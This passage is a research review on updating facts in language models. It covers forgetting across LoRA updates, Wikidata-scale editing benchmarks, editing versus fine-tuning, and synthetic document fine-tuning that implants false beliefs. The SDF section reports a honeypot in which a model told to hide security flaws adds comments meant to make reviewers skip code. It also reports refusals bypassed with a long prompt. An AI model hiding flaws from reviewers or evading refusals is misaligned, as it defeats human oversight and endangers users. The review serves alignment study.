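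That control still included recall questions. Abonizio and colleagues removed the questions and trained on only the three kinds of rewritten article. Accuracy was still well above the result for the original articles, but lower than with questions included. The drop was larger when GPT-4o had written the training questions than when Llama-2-7B had. GPT-4o had also written the test, so its training questions may have resembled the test questions more closely. In the SPA experiments, training on paraphrases without questions raised accuracy from 31% to 87%, and training on questions and answers raised it to 90%. Training questions that resemble the test questions can therefore add to a score, but most of the gain from varied text doesn't depend on them.

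### Earlier facts after later updates

Keeping a model current requires repeated updates, and each update may damage what the model learned from earlier ones. To measure this, O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty facts one at a time, training a new LoRA for each fact and merging it into the weights before starting the next. After the twentieth fact, they tested the model on the first nineteen with every type of question except the counterfactual, and graded the answers strictly.

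| Training method for all twenty facts | Accuracy on the first nineteen |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 27% or 31% |
| Varied training | 46% |

In distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt. The model in training learns to match the teacher's probabilities without the fact in its own prompt. The two scores for distillation on the model's own answers come from two ways of measuring the mismatch between the models' probabilities. All the distillation runs used the same 24 varied prompts but did worse than direct training on the written answers. With a second set of invented facts, accuracy was 2.9% after training on repeated statements and 36.8% after varied training.

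These runs changed the training data for all twenty facts at once, so they can't show whether varied training makes a fact more durable or makes later updates less destructive. A separate experiment tested both possibilities by teaching the model one fact and then ten others, and repeating this for 24 different starting facts.

| | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied training |
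|---|---|---|
| First fact: repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact: varied training | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied training on the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 46. Varying the training data for the first fact itself made no clear difference. A fact taught with varied data can therefore still become unusable after a series of updates that lack this variety.

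The shortcut that explains why a model uses a fact poorly may also explain why it forgets older ones. If training on repeated statements teaches a model to produce the newest sentence in response to almost any prompt, it will do so even when asked about an older fact. O'Neill and colleagues looked at the facts for which a model trained this way had failed every question. Of its 327 wrong answers, 225 contained material from a fact it had learned later.

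O'Neill and colleagues raise another possible explanation, which is that varied training may have preserved earlier facts partly because it changed the weights less. Twenty-four updates on one sentence change the weights more in total than 24 updates on varied examples, presumably because they all push the weights in much the same direction, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. A comparison in which both methods changed the weights by the same amount would separate the two effects.

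To reduce interference between updates, O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that pushes each new LoRA to respond to different directions in the model's activations than the earlier ones did. Accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7% with the penalty, little different from 44.4% without it. The overlap between updates was already under 1% of the maximum, so the penalty had little to remove.

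Varied training also did not prevent damage to other abilities. After the twenty updates, the model's average score on 100 unrelated tasks in math, general knowledge and formatting fell from 81% to 62%. This damage explains only part of the forgetting, because the same model answered 77% of the application and composition questions correctly when the researchers put each fact back into the prompt.

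### Traces of forgotten facts

A model that no longer gives an answer may still hold some of what it learned. O'Neill and colleagues measured this with the log-probability of a standard sentence stating each fact, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. They scaled it so that 0 is the value in the original model and 1 is the value right after training on the fact:

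remaining signal = (current − original) / (after training − original)

For example, if the log-probability was −20 in the original model, −4 right after training and −9 after later updates, the remaining signal is 11/16, or about 0.69.

After the twentieth update, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact in 54 cases across three runs. The median remaining signal in those cases was also 0.69. With varied training, the model had only three such failures.

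The signal is on a logarithmic scale, so a value of 0.69 does not mean that the model has kept 69% of the fact. In the example, the sentence is about 60,000 times as likely as it was originally, but only about 1/150 as likely as it was right after training. The measure also depends on a single sentence per fact, which a model might partly remember as a string of words. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not recover any of the forgotten answers.

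Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, did recover forgotten facts and propose a mechanism. They trained small models from scratch on two groups of synthetic biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned them only on new people. When the answers about the new people covered the same range as the answers for both groups, the models slowly forgot A and B. When the new answers overlapped only with those for B, accuracy on A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly declined. The models cannot have relearned A, because it never reappeared in training.

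To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that represents the subject of each fact as a list of numbers, called a key:

key = √α × (part shared by all facts) + √(1 − α) × (part specific to this fact)

Here α is between 0 and 1 and sets how alike the keys are. The specific parts are random and have almost nothing in common, so the overlap between any two keys is about α. When the network trains on new facts, it therefore also changes how it represents every old fact:

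change in an old fact's internal state ≈ −α × (average error slope on the new facts)

This change shifts all the old facts toward the new answers in the same way, so the old answers no longer rank highest. The differences between the old facts survive, so the model still contains those facts.

The recovery depends on normalization, a step in the network that rescales each internal state to a fixed size. As the shared shift grows, the part of the state that identifies each fact shrinks. Once the network has started to distinguish the new facts, this interferes with them too, so further training reduces the shift and the old answers return. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact build up and cause the slow, lasting decline.

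Palit and colleagues tested this by intervening in trained models. Subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse in a model trained on the biographies, and removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model. This makes it more plausible that some of the facts Qwen3 forgot were still there, especially since many of its wrong answers came from newer facts. However, more training on new facts may not bring old ones back. In the pretrained model, old facts returned without intervention only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to the answers.

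Developers may be able to prevent some of the loss by mixing other text into each update. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) traces forgetting to drift away from the original training data and finds that including such data in fine-tuning greatly reduces forgetting. If the original data are not available, the model can generate similar text itself. But most experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and a single new task, so how well the method would protect a larger model through twenty updates is uncertain.

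## Replacing outdated facts at the scale of Wikidata

Qwen3-4B lost many earlier facts after twenty updates, and FineTuneBench tested replaced facts with 50 medical and 50 coding questions. Keeping a model current requires far more changes than that. For *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) collected 506,035 questions and answers from five months of changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. They used this collection, WikiBigEdit, to update five open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

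### From database changes to questions

Wikidata stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Norway, capital, Oslo". A program compares two copies of the database from different dates and separates the facts that changed from those that stayed the same. It drops facts with very long names or non-Roman characters. It also drops facts whose subject and relation have several objects, since the question would have more than one right answer. GPT-3.5 turns each remaining fact into a question, such as "What is the color of Turnberry Lighthouse?" The changes run from February to July 2024 and form eight batches of about 27,000 to 122,000 questions.

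The models trained only on these questions. Four other sets served as tests:

- Rephrased questions, which GPT-4o mini wrote by rewording the originals.
- Persona questions, which ask the same thing in the voice of a detective, a pirate, a philosopher, a caveman or a casual friend.
- Multi-hop questions, each built from two changed facts. Podcasts take their name from the iPod, and Apple makes the iPod, so a question might ask who makes the thing that podcasts are named after. Only about 4% of the changes could be paired in this way.
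- Control questions about similar facts that should stay the same.

A last filter checked that each question named the right subject and relation and did not give away the answer.

Edits to Wikidata often do not reflect changes in the world. WikiBigEdit counts newly added facts as changed, and some of these are very old, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's teacher. Before any update, the five models already scored 41% to 50% on the training questions, though they did worse on facts from 2023 and 2024. WikiBigEdit also does not separate new facts from replaced ones, so it cannot show which are harder to learn.

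### The four methods

The first method was ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, with ten epochs on each batch before moving to the next. The second added merging, which averages the weights from before and after each batch:

merged weights = 0.75 × weights before + 0.25 × weights after

The model therefore keeps only a quarter of each batch's change. This slows learning but protects what was there before.

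The third method, model editing, changes selected weights so that one association changes and the rest stay as they were. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, which first finds the layer that matters most for the fact. ROME then replaces a weight matrix W in that layer with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors, so the layer's output for an input x becomes Wx + u(vᵀx). To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME picks v so that vᵀx is large when the text is about the Eiffel Tower and near zero otherwise, and u so that the output leads the model to predict "Rome". MEMIT makes many such edits at once and spreads them over several layers. WISE leaves the original weights unchanged and keeps edited copies in a side memory.

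For retrieval, Thede and colleagues stored every training question with its answer and put the two most similar pairs into the prompt. This roughly doubled the time a model took to answer.

### Accuracy as the updates accumulate

The table shows the average accuracy of the five models on each batch, measured after they received that batch. Model editing is missing because it failed long before the end of the first batch.

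| | Trained | Rephrased | Persona | Multi-hop | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 45% | 43% | 38% | 40% | 45% |
| LoRA | 53% | 47% | 39% | 37% | 38% |
| LoRA with merging | 63% | 58% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Retrieval | 97% | 84% | 73% | 49% | 54% |

LoRA's average is low partly because Mistral-7B's accuracy on the trained questions fell from 49% to 29%. Without Mistral-7B, LoRA averaged 59% on trained questions and 53% on rephrased ones.

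Plain LoRA did well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, covering most of the first three batches. Its accuracy then fell to its level before any update, or lower. Merging started more slowly, overtook plain LoRA at about 100,000 updates, and stayed stable to the end. It caused little forgetting, and later batches sometimes improved accuracy on earlier ones.

Merging raised accuracy by 18 points on the trained questions and 15 on the rephrased ones, so most of the gain remained after rewording. But accuracy also rose by 11 points on the control questions, which covered facts that were not updated. The models may have learned to give the right kind of answer, such as a short name instead of a sentence. If so, perhaps half of the gain on the trained questions did not come from learning the new facts. Retrieval also raised accuracy on the control questions, by 9 points, which fits this explanation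 because the prompt then contained two examples of a question with a short answer.

Retrieval's 97% is unsurprising because the stored text included the exact question. Its accuracy on rephrased questions from older batches fell as the store filled with similar entries. It helped little with multi-hop questions because the search found both necessary facts only about 10% of the time.

The direct editing methods collapsed much sooner. On Llama-2-7B, the accuracy of ROME and MEMIT fell to nearly zero within about 250 updates. WISE matched retrieval for a few hundred updates, but by 10,000 the model's accuracy had returned to its level before editing. MEMIT avoided the collapse when it made all 10,000 edits at once, but the model then answered fewer questions correctly than before editing.

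Newer editors keep working through more edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, over 20,000 edits. Both rescale the signal for each edit using a running average and spread from all earlier edits, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed that step. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes a version of MEMIT whose results after a series of edits match those of a single large batch. On Qwen3-8B, it kept working over tens of thousands of edits. The early collapse that Thede and colleagues found is therefore a problem of particular methods, and editing may not have to fail at this scale.

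### How editing benchmarks score a paraphrase

ROME and MEMIT fail on WikiBigEdit despite nearly perfect scores in earlier studies, partly because those studies used an easier test. CounterFact, the benchmark published with ROME, has 21,919 false facts for a model to learn. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) illustrates its scores with an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. After the edit, the model is given "The Eiffel Tower is in" and passes if it assigns "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris". The paraphrase score applies the same rule to "The location of the Eiffel Tower is", and a third score checks that the model still places the Louvre in Paris. A model that gives "Rome" 3%, "Paris" 2% and some other word 40% passes the first two tests, although it would almost never output "Rome".

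Many later studies instead measure the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly, using a procedure called teacher forcing. At each step, the test program gives the model the correct answer so far, regardless of what the model would have written. Suppose the right answer is "45 minutes" and the edited model would say "60 minutes". The model gets the first token wrong, but the program then gives it "45" and it correctly predicts "minutes", so its wrong answer scores 50%.

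The gap between teacher-forced accuracy and accuracy in free generation grows with the length of the answer. If a model predicts each token correctly 90% of the time when given the correct preceding tokens, its teacher-forced score is 90%, but its chance of writing a whole four-token answer correctly is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Teacher forcing also stops at the length of the correct answer, so the score doesn't reflect anything the model would have written next.

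Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this matters. They tested six methods on three open-weight models, making one edit at a time and starting from the original model each time. In the realistic version of the test, the prompt included an instruction, the model wrote freely until it stopped, and another language model marked the answer. They built their own benchmark, QAEdit, from questions that people had asked or written for quizzes and tests.

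| Benchmark | Original question: usual scoring | Original question: realistic | Rephrased: usual scoring | Rephrased: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 96% | 44% | 79% | 40% |
| CounterFact | 97% | 56% | 41% | 28% |
| QAEdit | 96% | 39% | 78% | 35% |

On QAEdit, realistic scoring cut accuracy on the original questions by 57 points, and rewording the questions then lowered it by only another 4. Most of the edits that failed on a paraphrase had already failed on the original question. The added instruction makes this comparison slightly less precise, because even the "original" question no longer looked exactly as it had during the edit.

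In further tests on Llama-3-8B, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the scoring at a time. The score of a fine-tuning method called FT-M fell from 94% to 80% when the model had to generate its own answer. A stricter version of the score fell from 75% to 53% when the model could continue past the length of the correct answer. The models often generated the right answer, then repeated or contradicted it. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one generated "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

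According to a later paper from some of the same researchers, earlier editing software left out the marker that ends an answer, so the models never learned to stop. Some of the edits that realistic scoring marked as failures had therefore taught the fact but not where the answer ends. Those edits still fail users, but the problem is much easier to fix than a failure to learn the fact.

When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, realistic accuracy on QAEdit fell to an average of 9.3% across six methods. This is described in the paper's text as the average without FT-M, but the paper's table shows that FT-M is included. FT-M, which editing researchers had treated as a weak baseline, scored 41%, while the other five methods averaged about 3%.

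### The dispute over fine-tuning as a baseline

Papers on model editing had long reported that fine-tuning overfits to the wording of the edit and damages other knowledge. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), an early defense of fine-tuning, acknowledged that the naive version does badly but found that two small changes could make it match specialized editors on large sets of edits. One was to compute the loss only on the answer, as standard SFT does.

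Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, blame the order of training. Editing studies had used what the researchers call depth-first training, in which the model trains on one fact until it is memorized, then moves on to the next and never returns. Normal fine-tuning is breadth-first, passing through the whole dataset once per epoch.

The comparison of depth-first and breadth-first training used 1,000 facts and kept the other settings unchanged. On Llama-3-8B, switching to breadth-first training raised FT-M's accuracy from 75% to nearly 100% on the original ZsRE questions, and from 67% to 92% on rephrased ones. For AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, accuracy on rephrased questions rose from 3% to 70%. After depth-first training with FT-M, the model retained 96% of the last 200 facts but only 51% of the first 200. After breadth-first training, it retained at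 least 97% of every group.

With breadth-first training alone, FT-M still damaged the models' general abilities. Basing each weight update on several facts instead of one removed much of that damage. Yang and colleagues then searched for the best weights to train and chose a single matrix in one layer for Llama and Qwen, and one whole layer for Mistral. They named the result LocFT-BF and tested it on 3,000 WikiBigEdit questions that none of the three models could already answer. The models wrote their answers freely, and every method now trained them to produce the end marker. Each entry gives accuracy on trained questions, then on rephrased ones.

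| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99% / 74% | 99% / 75% | 99% / 53% |
| UltraEdit | 73% / 65% | 34% / 27% | 74% / 59% |
| RLEdit | 71% / 63% | 61% / 46% | 66% / 59% |
| AlphaEdit | 65% / 51% | 3% / 4% | 5% / 4% |
| WISE | 30% / 27% | 38% / 33% | 34% / 31% |
| MEMIT | 11% / 11% | 12% / 10% | 31% / 25% |

Fine-tuning was clearly the most accurate method on the trained questions. Its lead was smaller on rephrased questions, where it was less accurate than two of the editors on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy on rephrased questions was about 75% of accuracy on trained questions for LocFT-BF and 90% for UltraEdit. These results partly support the old complaint that fine-tuning ties facts too closely to the wording of the training questions, even though it teaches many more facts than the editors do.

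LocFT-BF used only one training question per fact, and more varied data helped. CounterFact's "paraphrases" are mostly the original prompt with unrelated text in front. When Yang and colleagues added five random openings to each training prompt, accuracy on these paraphrases rose from 12% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 33% to 51% for Llama-3-8B. MEMIT and AlphaEdit already used such openings, which had given them an advantage on this benchmark.

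The paper also contains some of the best evidence on model size. Yang and colleagues taught 1,000 ZsRE facts to four Qwen2.5 models, and all four answered about 99% of the trained questions. Accuracy on rephrased questions was lower in the larger models, falling from 83% with 7 billion parameters to about 78% with 14 billion and between 65% and 70% with 32 and 72 billion. However, the researchers searched for the best layer to train only in the smallest model and used simple rules to choose one in the others, so the larger models may have been trained at worse layers. After training on 100,000 facts, the largest model still answered 99.8% of the trained questions and 58% of the rephrased ones, and its general abilities fell by only about 2 points.

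Breadth-first training needs all the updates at once, but real updates arrive over time. Yang and colleagues suggest that a developer can keep every past update and retrain on the whole collection, or save up new ones and add them in batches. On Llama-3-8B, training took about half a second per fact, or 27 minutes for 3,000. At that rate, training on all of WikiBigEdit would take about three days, which is practical every month or so but not every time a fact changes.

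Thede and colleagues' results show why keeping the old updates matters. They trained with LoRA breadth-first within each batch but never returned to earlier batches, and accuracy eventually declined.

### Damage to other answers

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) come closest to a reply in *KLOD*. They reran LocFT-BF on 3,000 facts and confirmed that it teaches the model almost all of them. But they also measured locality, the share of unrelated prompts on which the model's predictions stay the same. Yang and colleagues had replaced this measure with tests of general ability.

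| Llama-3-8B after 3,000 facts | Trained | Rephrased | Locality | General ability (62% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: LocFT-BF | 100% | 56% | 2% | 42% |
| CounterFact: KLOD | 100% | 47% | 45% | 61% |
| ZsRE: LocFT-BF | 100% | 89% | 51% | 62% |
| ZsRE: KLOD | 100% | 87% | 86% | 61% |

On CounterFact, LocFT-BF changed nearly every answer that should have stayed the same. General ability also fell by 20 points in this rerun, whereas Yang and colleagues found almost no loss with the same model and benchmark. The reason for the difference is unclear. These scores use teacher forcing, so the rephrased column is not comparable with the results above for freely written answers.

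Jeong and colleagues think the ordinary loss is partly responsible. It keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new answer even when the model already prefers it, and it does not control what happens to the probabilities of all the other words. Their method, KLOD, uses a loss that stops at a chosen probability, here 0.85:

loss = max(0, logit(0.85) − logit(p)), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

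The loss is about 5.6 when p is 0.02 and zero once p reaches 0.85. Two further penalties limit changes to the relative probabilities of the other possible answers and to the model's predictions within the prompt. On Llama-3-8B, this preserved far more unrelated answers but lowered accuracy on rephrased CounterFact questions by 8 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, KLOD improved both, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

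Editing can also do better than fine-tuning when the two methods have about the same side effects on other answers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that write by filling in blanks instead of adding one word at a time, and in this comparison editing carried over to paraphrases much better than fine-tuning did. But a good paraphrase score doesn't prove that an edited model has learned what the fact means. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), edited models tended to give the new answer even after "is not", where it was wrong.

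## Implanting false facts with synthetic documents

Some of the most demanding tests of whether a model can use a trained fact come from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Several alignment experiments need a model to act on a false statement as if it were true, not just repeat it. Researchers usually implant such statements with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on thousands of invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all treat the statement as true. Because SDF uses so many varied documents, it gives some idea of how much extra text can help a model use a fact.

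### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The procedure that later studies follow comes largely from Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. One of their false claims is that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The steps are:

1. The researchers supply a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model reduces the description to key facts and lists the kinds of document that might mention each one.
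3. The same model turns each kind into more specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea.
4. It then revises every document to remove contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name here]".
5. The researchers fine-tune the target model on the documents, usually 40,000 of them for one epoch, and question it.

Training on synthetic documents works like continued pretraining. A model trained only on these documents tends to bring up the implanted claim even when it is irrelevant. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) reduce this by adding 40,000 ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a short tag, which they exclude from the loss. The model then learns to raise the claim unprompted mainly after the tag, but still states it when a question calls for it.

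### Why alignment researchers want it

Wang and colleagues suggest several uses for implanting false facts. Researchers could give a model false information about itself or its situation and study how it behaves. They could overwrite dangerous knowledge with harmless errors, or mislead a misaligned model about how closely its developers monitor it. They could also set up a honeypot, a situation in which a misaligned model would reveal its misalignment.

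Wang and colleagues tried two of these. To overwrite dangerous knowledge, they trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on false instructions for tasks such as making methamphetamine. When they later got past its refusals with a very long prompt, the model almost always gave the false instructions.

For the honeypot, the researchers implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". They then told the model to hide security flaws in its code. It sometimes added such comments, which a developer could search for. But when it saw a true and a false account side by side, it almost always identified the claim as false. A model can therefore act on a claim that it rejects when asked, whereas the usual failure in fine-tuning is that the model accepts a claim when asked but doesn't act on it. The honeypot also worked when the claim was only in the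 prompt, so this experiment does not show that fine-tuning is necessary.

Developers can also use the same kind of training for things they want a model to learn. In 2026, Anthropic described training Claude on synthetic documents that fit Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave.

### The 2025 test of plausible and absurd claims

Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku for most of their experiments and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and R1 Distill 70B, a reasoning model. They chose four false claims of each of three kinds:

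| Kind of claim | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | President Trump announced the $500 billion Stargate project for AI infrastructure | He announced a $5 billion project called Gateway |
| Event before the cutoff | A Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla | She upheld it |
| Egregiously false claim | Gravity follows an inverse square law | It follows an inverse cube law |

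In this report's terms, the claims about later events are new facts, and most of the others are replaced facts.

The first of four tests was a multiple-choice question about details of the false account. The second offered a choice between the true and false versions, and the third was an open-ended question. In the fourth and hardest, the model read full descriptions of both versions and reasoned about which was more likely to be true.

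After fine-tuning, the models moved toward the false version on the first three tests for every kind of claim. On the last test, they became better at recognizing the truth, especially when the claim was implausible. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku solved a physics problem using an inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. But it rejected the law after reading both descriptions.

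Some of the scores overstate the effect of training. Even before fine-tuning, the models sometimes tended to pick the false version of a recent event, probably because the true events were surprising. They also declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions on recent events before training and about a fifth after it, and the reported scores cover only the questions they answered.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models with a probe. They collected a middle layer's activations, the numbers it produces while processing text, for 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. The probe was then a single direction:

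direction = average activation on true statements − average activation on false statements

On simple statements about cities and the sizes of numbers, this direction separated true from false with 95% accuracy. It also classified many of the implanted claims as true and their true counterparts as false.

### Three criteria for how deeply a model holds a fact

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether an implanted claim works like knowledge from the original training. They proposed three criteria:

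- The model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning.
- It keeps to the claim when someone challenges it or asks it to check its own answer.
- Its internal activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

They tested 24 claims, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B with one claim per fine-tuned copy. A fourth kind, which they call subtle, sounds plausible but contradicts technical knowledge, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.

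The researchers compared SDF with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the best one. For weight editing, they split each description into single-sentence facts and applied them with AlphaEdit. This was a hard test for AlphaEdit because it is designed to replace one short association at a time. Adding more rewordings of each fact did not consistently help.

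To test whether a model believed that cakes should be baked at 450°F, the researchers could ask it directly for the right oven temperature. They could also test it indirectly by asking it to write software for a smart oven, or to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which would be higher if their ovens ran 100 degrees hotter. As a challenge, they told a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to think critically and look for contradictions before answering. In one response, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

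Overall, both SDF and prompting led models to use the false claims in indirect tasks, though often not the egregious ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed. Another false claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices set by Fibonacci ratios, and that a fictional Dr. Elena Marconi discovered this in 2018. When the researchers asked for help with a failing trading program, the fine-tuned model built those ratios into the code and cited Marconi. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the request had already mentioned that traders seem to cluster their orders at certain percentages, and real traders do use Fibonacci levels. The AlphaEdit model suggested them too, but didn't cite the invented research.

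### How the claims held up under challenge

The difference between SDF and prompting appeared when the researchers challenged the models. One false claim was that Kansas voters narrowly approved an amendment in August 2022 to remove abortion rights from the state constitution. In fact, 59% voted against it. These are sample responses:

| Question or challenge | Model fine-tuned on documents | Model with the claim in its prompt |
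|---|---|---|
| Did the amendment pass? | Yes, by 52% to 48% | Yes, by 52% to 48% |
| Same question, after a warning that the model was just fine-tuned on something false | Yes | No |
| "Another model wrote this answer. What is false in it?" | Quibbles over a detail, then repeats that it passed | No, 59% voted against it |
| Four-turn debate with another AI model | Defends the result | Concedes that its account has problems |

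The debate is the least convincing of these tests. The opposing model's main argument was that such a narrow win could not have had such immediate legal effects, which is weak enough that a well-informed person might also have rejected it. The warning and the request to find an error are better evidence, because in both cases the prompted model returned to the true fact and the fine-tuned model did not.

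Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it mostly repeated itself. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

Egregious claims were much less stable. Many models that used the inverse cube law or a similar claim in direct answers rejected it when prompted to criticize a text containing it. On most tests, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how well claims held up after training.

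The model often abandoned even plausible implanted claims when it was given a full account of the truth as a web search result. But a false search result misled the original model just as easily, so the test may reflect how strongly models follow text in the prompt more than a weakness of SDF. Even so, when developers update a model by fine-tuning, an outdated search result could undo the update for that conversation.

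### What the probes found

Both SDF and prompting made most of the false claims look true on probes like the one Wang and colleagues used. The prompted models still abandoned those claims under pressure, so passing this kind of probe does not guarantee that a model will maintain a claim.

Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims and added 20 claims on which they had not trained the model. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe to separate true from false on the other 59 and tested it on that one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the false events from after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it.

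A probe may detect a claim for reasons other than the model's disbelief. The synthetic documents contained words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected that difference. The true implanted claims were a control for such quirks, but may not have accounted for all of them.

### The effect of varied documents

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of varied training by keeping the training set at 40,000 documents and changing how many different prompts they used to generate it. With one prompt, the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Using more prompts barely affected answers to direct questions, but it made the models much better at using the claim to complete tasks, reason about implications and make estimates. O'Neill and colleagues found much the same pattern with only 24 examples per fact.

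Wang and colleagues found that a million tokens of paraphrases worked about as well as a million tokens of documents. They measured this by showing the model the true account and the implanted false one and asking which was true. Because they asked about the claim directly, the result is consistent with the finding that variety matters mostly when a model has to use a fact indirectly.

Consistency between the documents also mattered, but the apparent authority of their sources made little difference. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on each document saying it was synthetic and contained something false. The notice weakened the model's belief only in the egregious claims. A developer who trains on a mix of documents therefore can't rely on warning labels to stop a model from learning the errors in them.

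### Larger models

SDF worked at least as well on larger models. Slocum and colleagues tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Scores on open-ended questions were already high and changed little with size, while scores on the two tests that compared the true and false versions stayed level or rose. GPT-4.1, trained on synthetic conversations instead of documents, was among the highest-scoring models. This is one of the few results for a newer commercial model, but it can't be compared with results from FineTuneBench, which used a single question per fact.

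These results also show the opposite trend to the tests of LocFT-BF, in which larger Qwen2.5 models did worse on rephrased questions. The difference may come from the training data. LocFT-BF used one wording per fact, and a larger model may be better able to memorize the exact question, but no experiment has tested this.

### Replications and criticism

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* replicates some of the work by Wang and colleagues and argues that the main problem is measurement. A language model has many belief-like tendencies, which can be inconsistent with each other, as the gravity example shows. The test that matters therefore depends on the purpose. A developer updating a drug guideline needs the model to use the new rule in patient cases, but may not care whether it would defend the rule in a long debate.

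In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research also found that their models could recall implanted facts when asked but often did not use them in tasks. They got better results after removing the tag and, in some experiments, the ordinary web pages. Slocum and colleagues had added both to keep the model from mentioning the claim too often. Writing documents closer to the task also helped. For a test about rewriting TypeScript code, for example, they suggest documents about European rules for TypeScript code instead of general ones about careful programming.

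Their most effective change was to put the test's own prompts at the start of the training documents. This makes sense if the goal is to produce a certain behavior in one test, but it makes the result poor evidence that the model can use the fact elsewhere. SDF also made some models much worse as chat assistants. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ended 2% to 10% of its responses in gibberish after SDF, and general test scores fell. Wang and colleagues had found little loss of ability in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, but large losses in GPT-4o mini, which they blamed on having to fit the documents into OpenAI's chat format.

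Training a smaller model on a false claim may change too many of its other beliefs or too few. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training changed related beliefs in the expected direction in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but also changed unrelated ones. The 8-billion-parameter version preserved unrelated beliefs better, but its related beliefs did not always change.

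Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, partially replicated the study by Wang and colleagues, using Qwen3-8B. The replication is not fully independent, because Roger also worked on the original study. They fine-tuned 25 copies of the model, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim, and compared them with a single model trained to accept any claim placed in a special part of its prompt.

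On simple questions about claims it had not seen in training, the single model acted on the claim without citing the prompt 65% of the time after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. The copies trained on individual claims held to them better when challenged, but they also became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, a side effect that the single model mostly avoided.

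### Cost, and use for ordinary updates

The documents in the study by Slocum and colleagues average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them come to 20 million tokens for one claim. Generating them cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano. Other methods in this report used far less text:

| Study | Training text |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (LocFT-BF) | One question and answer per fact |
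| O'Neill and colleagues | 24 short examples per fact |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 10,000 characters per fact |
| Tang and colleagues (SPA) | About 600,000 tokens per short passage |
| Slocum and colleagues | About 20 million tokens per claim |

The comparison is a little unfair to SDF because each claim comes with a story of several paragraphs. SDF also had to overcome what the model already knew, and plausible claims needed less training. Models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, a smaller set of documents repeated over several epochs worked about as well as a larger one. Højmark and Scheurer likewise often got their best results from three epochs.

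Even so, the method would be expensive for routine updates. At 20 million tokens per change, the 506,035 changes in WikiBigEdit would need about 10 trillion tokens, which would cost about $8 million to generate with GPT-4.1 nano, before any training. Using 2,000 documents per change would reduce the total to about 500 billion tokens and $400,000, but models only began to accept the claims at that number of documents. SDF is more realistic for a few important changes, such as a new safety rule that a model must apply in many situations.

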